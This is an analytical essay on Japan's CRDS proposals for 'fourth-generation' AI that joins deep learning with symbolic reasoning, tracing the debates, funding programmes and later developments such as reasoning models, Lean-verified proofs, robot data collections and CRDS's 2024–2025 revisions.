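Tadahiro Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University thought that AI researchers often confused two meanings of "symbol". In logic and programming, a symbol is a token that a system manipulates by rules. In everyday life, it is a sign, such as a word or a gesture, whose meaning depends on how people use it. Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerns the tokens, so it doesn't arise in AI that isn't built from them. Taniguchi knew of no solid evidence that the brain contains such tokens. He said the problem worth solving was how a machine could keep up with signs whose meanings shift between homes, offices and countries.

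His evidence came from Neuro-SERKET, a framework for connecting separately built modules. Taniguchi, Nakamura and colleagues (*Neuro-SERKET*, 2019) tested it on pictures of handwritten digits paired with recordings of people saying them. Two modules grouped the pictures and two grouped the sounds, without any labels. When the team connected the modules without training them together, clustering accuracies were 62% and 27%. Training them together raised accuracy above 90%.

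Training together helps because the modules exchange probabilities. Suppose a digit is 60% likely to be a 1 and 40% likely to be a 7 judging by the picture, but 20% likely to be a 1 and 80% likely to be a 7 judging by the sound. If both digits are equally common and the two clues are independent, multiplying gives 0.12 for the 1 and 0.32 for the 7, so the 7 is about 73% likely. Each module can then learn from the combined probabilities. Taniguchi called the test rather artificial, and since it involved no deduction, it provides little evidence about whether reasoning can emerge in the same way. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) mentions a real robot that learned language and behaviour at the same time with this framework, but describes the wider project as preliminary.

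Hideyuki Nakashima, who chaired the session, thought both speakers were too committed to building from the bottom up. He distinguished prediction, which stays on the physical level, from anticipation, which goes up to a level of symbols and stories and then returns to the physical level. His example was an illusion in which a square in the shadow of a cylinder looks lighter than another square of the same grey. He argued that people see it this way because they know about shadows, and that deep learning would need a layer of symbols on top to do the same. The example is weak, because the illusion persists even after a person has measured the squares. This suggests that any knowledge of shadows involved is fast and automatic, and that explicit reasoning does not override it.

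Tetsuya Ogata, a roboticist at Waseda University, gave a better argument for a hybrid at the January workshop. He said that Matsuo's approach paid little attention to "strong" symbols, which hold in every context, such as one plus one equals two. A machine might discover these by itself, but that would be very hard, and people already have systems of symbols that it could use. Matsuo's theory about the origin of reasoning could be entirely right and still not answer this point. For example, Taniguchi's own team won a convenience store service contest in 2018 with a robot that used handwritten rules for much of its software.

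Abroad, Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus were having a similar argument. In a 2019 lecture, Bengio sought to achieve System 2 reasoning within deep learning. Instead of rules, he proposed building in the assumption that most events directly affect only a few things. A network that describes a room in terms of loosely connected concepts can predict the effect of moving a cup without reconsidering everything else in the room. According to Matsuo, Marcus saw deep learning as one of several techniques, to be combined with symbols, and accused Bengio of changing his mind about the importance of symbols. Bengio replied that his concepts were not symbols in the traditional sense, and that deep learning was not tied to the neural networks of the day. Matsuo sided with Bengio. But if any architecture that learns can count as deep learning, it is hard to see what result could prove Bengio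 wrong. It is easier to test whether a system can learn to reason without being given rules of inference.

### What later systems showed

Matsuo and Bengio were right that deep learning can produce the kind of inference Matsuo's listener asked about. To make a reasoning model, developers take a language model trained to predict text and have it attempt many problems whose answers they can check. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. The resulting models carry out this kind of inference without anyone programming it in.

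However, Matsuo was wrong about the order. He thought perception and movement had to be built first, and that simply feeding pictures and text into the same network was a mistake. AI companies started with text and took roughly the approach he rejected. Their models are still weaker at perception than at language, which fits his theory but could have other causes.

Mathematics shows what symbolic programs can still add, both as reasoners within a system and as tools it uses. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, contains a symbolic reasoner, a deduction engine that derives everything it can from a geometry problem. When the engine can derive nothing more, a language model suggests an extra point or line. The engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with these suggestions. AlphaProof, announced later that year, uses a symbolic tool. Its network proposes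 the steps of a proof, and Lean, a proof-checking language, accepts or rejects them, so the symbolic part mostly checks reasoning that the network has found.

AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people translated the problems into formal language. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on that year's problems, working entirely in ordinary language. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but the later results show that a formal checker was not necessary to reach that level.

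A checker matters more as proofs get longer. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 100-step proof is right only 37% of the time. In 2026, AI systems proved major open problems in mathematics, and Lean verified several of the proofs, so mathematicians did not have to trust the models' reasoning. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Combining AI with Lean is close to what Ogata recommended, which was to let the network explore and use an existing human system of strong symbols to determine what is correct.

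In CRDS's classification, a neural network whose output a program checks afterwards is the loosest type of combination, which CRDS had considered not enough to overcome the limits of deep learning. This approach works well in mathematics because a problem can be written down completely, as Asoh had said of positions in Go. A household robot has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify that it has picked up the right glass, so the case for a tighter combination is strongest for such robots.

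## Funding, reception and CRDS's later revisions

CRDS also valued robots for reasons of national strategy. In 2020 the United States and China were far outspending Japan on AI, and American internet companies held far more data. CRDS hoped that a new generation of AI would start a new competition that Japan could enter early, before either country had a lead.

### The bet on a new contest

The Japanese government's AI Strategy 2019 had already picked two strengths to build on: reliable, high-quality AI, which it called "Trusted Quality AI", and AI for the physical world, including factories, health care and transport. Japan could collect data from what people and machines do at work, whereas American companies collected it through internet services. CRDS added another strength, Japanese research on the brain and on robots that develop as children do. It also suggested that Japanese people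 tend to see robots as friends, while people abroad often see them as tools or enemies, and that this might lead to distinctively Japanese technology.

The research was an asset, since symbol emergence robotics had developed in Japan. The remark about friendly robots was speculation. CRDS's claim that nobody was ahead fits poorly with its own account of research abroad. DARPA was already spending heavily on its third wave, and CRDS expected competition to intensify quickly after Bengio's lecture at a conference with 12,000 participants. CRDS cited the first Tokyo symposium, held almost two years before that lecture, as evidence of an early start, but a symposium without a concrete method gave Japan only a small lead.

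The bet also assumed that new ideas would matter more than money. In January 2020, two months before the proposal came out, researchers at OpenAI published evidence that pointed the other way. They found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, roughly

error ∝ C^(−0.05),

as long as the model and its training data grow too. With a thousand times as much computing, the error is 1000^(−0.05), or about 0.71, of what it was. A 29% improvement is a poor return on a thousandfold increase, but it is predictable, and a company that can afford it does not need a new principle to make progress. A few months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT. CRDS later credited these "scaling laws" with speeding up the race to build larger models.

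### Ten years, shared computers and experience data

CRDS wanted its first three tasks (learning without labels, safety in the real world and reasoning in context) to produce usable results within three to five years. It accepted partial solutions because companies already needed them. It allowed ten years for the fourth task, the search for common principles. CRDS expected the practical work to stall at some point and hoped that the research on principles would by then offer a solution.

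The proposal recommended starting with JST's basic research programmes, which could support a wide range of researchers while nobody knew which approach was best. Three national AI centres would then help build up the work. CRDS worried that researchers had crowded into deep learning, which gave companies good performance and universities an easy route to publications. It wanted funding and conference events to draw younger people to the new direction.

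University laboratories could no longer afford enough computing on their own, so CRDS also called for shared use of large public machines such as ABCI and the supercomputer Fugaku. This advice held up well. In 2023 Preferred Networks, ELYZA and the National Institute of Informatics used ABCI to develop Japanese language models, although these were the kind of AI that CRDS wanted to move beyond.

CRDS's most original request was for "experience data", meaning records of chains of action in the real world. For someone making tea, the record might include what the person sees, hears, touches and says, along with the position of the kettle and cup at each moment. CRDS proposed that industry, universities and government collect this data together in fields such as manufacturing, robotics, education and medicine. It also suggested trialling new remote, interactive services to gather research data.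 This was a good idea, as much of today's robot data comes from people steering robots by remote control.

CRDS wrote that hardly anyone in the world had begun to build such data on a large scale. That was roughly true in 2020. EPIC-Kitchens, a well-known collection from 2018, held 55 hours of cooking filmed with head-mounted cameras. Much larger collections followed:

- Google recorded about 130,000 robot demonstrations over 17 months to train RT-1, a robot control system that it presented in December 2022.
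- Ego4D, from Meta and a group of universities that included the University of Tokyo, contains about 3,670 hours of daily life filmed from the wearer's point of view.
- Open X-Embodiment, which Google DeepMind and many university laboratories released in 2023, pools more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot.

In Japan, companies and researchers founded the AI Robot Association in December 2024 to collect and share robot data, with Tetsuya Ogata as its head. CRDS had therefore identified the right resource, but Japan was not the first to collect it. The collections consist mostly of images, movements and descriptions in words, with little about touch or force, so they are still narrower than what CRDS had in mind.

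### The trusted AI objective

Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT, sets strategic objectives, under which JST opens funding programmes. In June 2020 Fukushima told the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence that CRDS's work on integrated AI had led to that year's objective, "trusted AI". He admitted that the name sounded like a different subject. According to CRDS's report on the session, the objective had three layers. The bottom layer was AI technology, to be advanced by joining deep learning with knowledge and symbolic reasoning. The two layers above it were engineering for safety and reliability, and support for people making their own decisions.

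The upper layers match the two proposals CRDS published in 2018, and the session report lists both among the sources of the objective. The fourth-generation proposal therefore supplied one part of a larger plan. It probably influenced the objective before it was published, because JST was already taking applications on 9 June, about three months after the proposal came out. Fukushima was in a good position to know where the objective came from, but he was describing his own team's success.

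Three programmes followed. Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics headed one under CREST, which funds teams, and Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University headed one under PRESTO, which funds individual researchers. Both programmes had "trusted AI" in their titles. Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo headed the third, on using AI to renew academic disciplines, under ACT-X, which funds younger researchers. Fukushima also listed a call on AI and simulation from another JST programme, managed by Takashi Washio of Osaka University. CRDS had consulted Kuniyoshi and Washio for the proposal. None of the four titles refers to symbols or reasoning. The simulation call comes closest to matching one of CRDS's six types of integrated AI, but that type does not need symbolic logic.

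Some of the funded work matched the proposal. Kentaro Inui, who had warned CRDS at the January workshop that it was mixing two problems, led a CREST team that set out to build AI that could use knowledge and reasoning to explain itself in language. Other CREST teams from the same year worked on the upper layers. Takayuki Ito's team developed software to help large groups reach agreement online, and Isao Echizen's team worked on detecting fake media. Because a project could serve the objective fully without joining learning with symbols, the total spent on trusted AI is a poor measure of support for fourth-generation AI.

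By 2024 public money was also going into the technology that the fourth generation was meant to replace. That February the economy ministry launched GENIAC, a scheme that helps companies and universities pay for the computing needed to train large models. CRDS lists ten projects in the first round. One, from Fujitsu, used knowledge graphs, continuing the approach the company had taken with Deep Tensor. Most of the others aimed to build larger, cheaper or more accurate language models.

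### What the audience of 2020 shows

More than 230 people attended the June 2020 session, about a tenth of those at the conference. That is a good turnout for a technical session, but it is little evidence of whether they agreed with the proposal. CRDS had organised the session to encourage research in the direction it proposed, and both invited speakers, Matsuo and Taniguchi, were already working in that direction. Fukushima also invited applications to the new programmes at the session, so some listeners may have come for the funding.

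Interest abroad is also weak evidence of the proposal's influence. Besides Bengio's lecture, CRDS mentions a panel at a large American AI conference in February 2020, where Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun discussed the two modes of thought with Daniel Kahneman. Both events took place before the proposal came out, but they suggest that CRDS had chosen a subject that leading researchers considered important.

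The Japanese systems that CRDS later cited as progress would probably also have been developed without the proposal. They came from Ogata and Taniguchi, who had both spoken at the Tokyo symposia and were continuing existing work. Ogata's robot learned to fold towels by predicting its next sensory input, and Taniguchi's learned to recognise and name places by interacting with its surroundings.

### Generation 3.5

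The subtitles of CRDS's surveys of AI research show how its concerns changed. In June 2021 the subtitle was "Japan's path to winning" (日本の勝ち筋). In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was "The impact of foundation models and generative AI". A foundation model is a very large network, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.

In March 2024, after interviewing more than 50 experts, CRDS published a new strategic proposal, *Research and Development on Next Generation AI Models*. CRDS called foundation models "generation 3.5" because it judged that they had the same basic design as third-generation AI and differed mainly in size. It kept "fourth generation", now with a question mark, for whatever would overcome their weaknesses. Its diagram shows the 2020 idea as a small circle inside a larger one, which represents the wider range of possibilities that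 CRDS now considered.

This kept the numbering but changed the meaning of "fourth generation". In 2020 the term meant a system that joined deep learning with symbolic reasoning, but by 2024 it meant any successor that solved certain problems, which is close to how DARPA had defined its third wave. The generation numbers also stopped matching those of the AI booms, since CRDS's 2025 survey describes generation 3.5 as setting off the fourth boom.

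The 2024 proposal names five problems: heavy use of resources, clumsy action in the real world, weak logic, doubtful reliability and doubtful safety. CRDS rated four approaches by how far they might help:

| Approach | Resources | Real-world action | Logic | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add tools and training to existing models | Worse | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
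| Find out how the models work and improve the design | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Take new principles from human intelligence | Good | Good | Good | Limited | Good |
| Develop AI through its relations with people and society | Unknown | Limited | Limited | Good | Good |

Symbolic reasoning now appeared mainly as part of the approach based on human intelligence. CRDS still argued that explicit control would make AI safer and that deduction could reduce the data needed, because a system reasoning from the top down can work out which facts it needs and fetch only those. But it gave equal prominence to predictive coding, a theory from brain science that needs no symbols.

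According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual signal. It can change the prediction, which is learning, or act on the world to change the signal. For example, a robot that expects its elbow to be bent at 30 degrees but senses 20 can revise its expectation to 20 or move the elbow until it senses 30. The same rule covers perception and movement, and CRDS had hoped to find this kind of common principle through its fourth task.

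The ratings favour the approach based on human intelligence, but they compare what prototypes were expected to do with how released products performed. Millions of people were already using foundation models and running into their faults, while the brain-inspired prototypes had been tested much less. CRDS's rating of foundation models' logic as "limited" also soon became outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, which showed that developers could improve logic a great deal without abandoning the existing design.

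CRDS also revised its competitive argument, now advising against competing with the large foreign companies, which led even in basic research. It argued that Japan should instead own the AI it needed for its own problems, above all a shrinking workforce, so that it would not depend on foreign services. A single training run for a leading model already cost billions of yen, so CRDS called for a network of institutions that would share computers, data and models. CRDS still thought basic research would give Japan a chance to lead in the next phase, though it was less hopeful than in 2020.

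The figures explain this caution. LLM-jp, an open project centred on the National Institute of Informatics, released a model with 13 billion parameters in October 2023 and one with 172 billion in December 2024. CRDS put the larger one in the class of GPT-3, which was by then more than four years old. But the project also aims to find out how such models work, and an open model can be useful for that without being the strongest.

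### The 2025 survey

In *人工知能研究の新潮流2025*, CRDS wrote that foundation models had partly overcome the three limits it had listed in 2020. It replaced them with four problems: resource efficiency, acting in the real world, logic and accuracy, and reliability and safety. Resource efficiency still included the cost of computing, but the need for labelled data was no longer listed. Acting in the real world replaced the earlier limit on handling unfamiliar situations, and the last two problems divided up the earlier limit concerning meaning and explanation.

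CRDS grouped the remedies into three approaches, treating the study of how models work and the improvement of existing models as one. It doubted that any single approach would solve all four problems and wanted researchers to combine them. CRDS still put a question mark after "fourth generation" and still treated deductive reasoning as only one element of the approach based on human intelligence.

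CRDS also gave symbols another role under the approach based on relations with others, where it described Taniguchi's hypothesis of collective predictive coding. This hypothesis extends prediction from one brain to a group. It holds that language arises as members of the group interact and settle on signs that help them all predict the world. These symbols are a product of intelligence in a society, whereas the 2020 proposal called for people to supply AI with ready-made knowledge and rules.

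CRDS's account of AI reasoning conflicted with some of its own evidence. It reported that o1 performed at PhD level on science questions and matched the top 500 students in a qualifying test for the US mathematical olympiad. Yet it also wrote that generative AI only predicts what comes next and does not reason logically. Elsewhere it said that foundation models had partly covered System 2 but had not fully achieved it. This position is easier to defend, because a model can reason well on many problems and still make mistakes that a formal logic program would not.

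AI was changing so quickly that part of the CRDS survey became outdated before publication. One passage states that Chinese models had not necessarily spread outside China, but a footnote corrects this because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model just before the text went to press. R1 was open for others to use and reportedly matched o1 at a lower cost.

CRDS's 2020 concern looks much better founded for robots. The survey has a section on "physical AI systems", meaning robots, self-driving cars and drones that use the latest AI, and argues that they will need ideas from all three approaches. Its first example is PaLM-SayCan, which Google and its sister company Everyday Robots presented in August 2022. A language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for a request, and a second network estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill from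 where it stands. The robot multiplies the two estimates and chooses the skill with the highest result. If someone spills a drink, "use the vacuum cleaner" might score 0.5 for usefulness but 0.1 for likelihood of success, which gives 0.05. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.27, so the robot reaches for the sponge.

This joins language with the physical world, as CRDS had wanted, but the parts exchange only scores, so it would count as a loose combination. RT-1, which followed four months later, instead used one network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. CRDS judged that such robots were still at the research and prototype stage in December 2024, which left Japan more time than it had with language models, although American companies had already entered the field.
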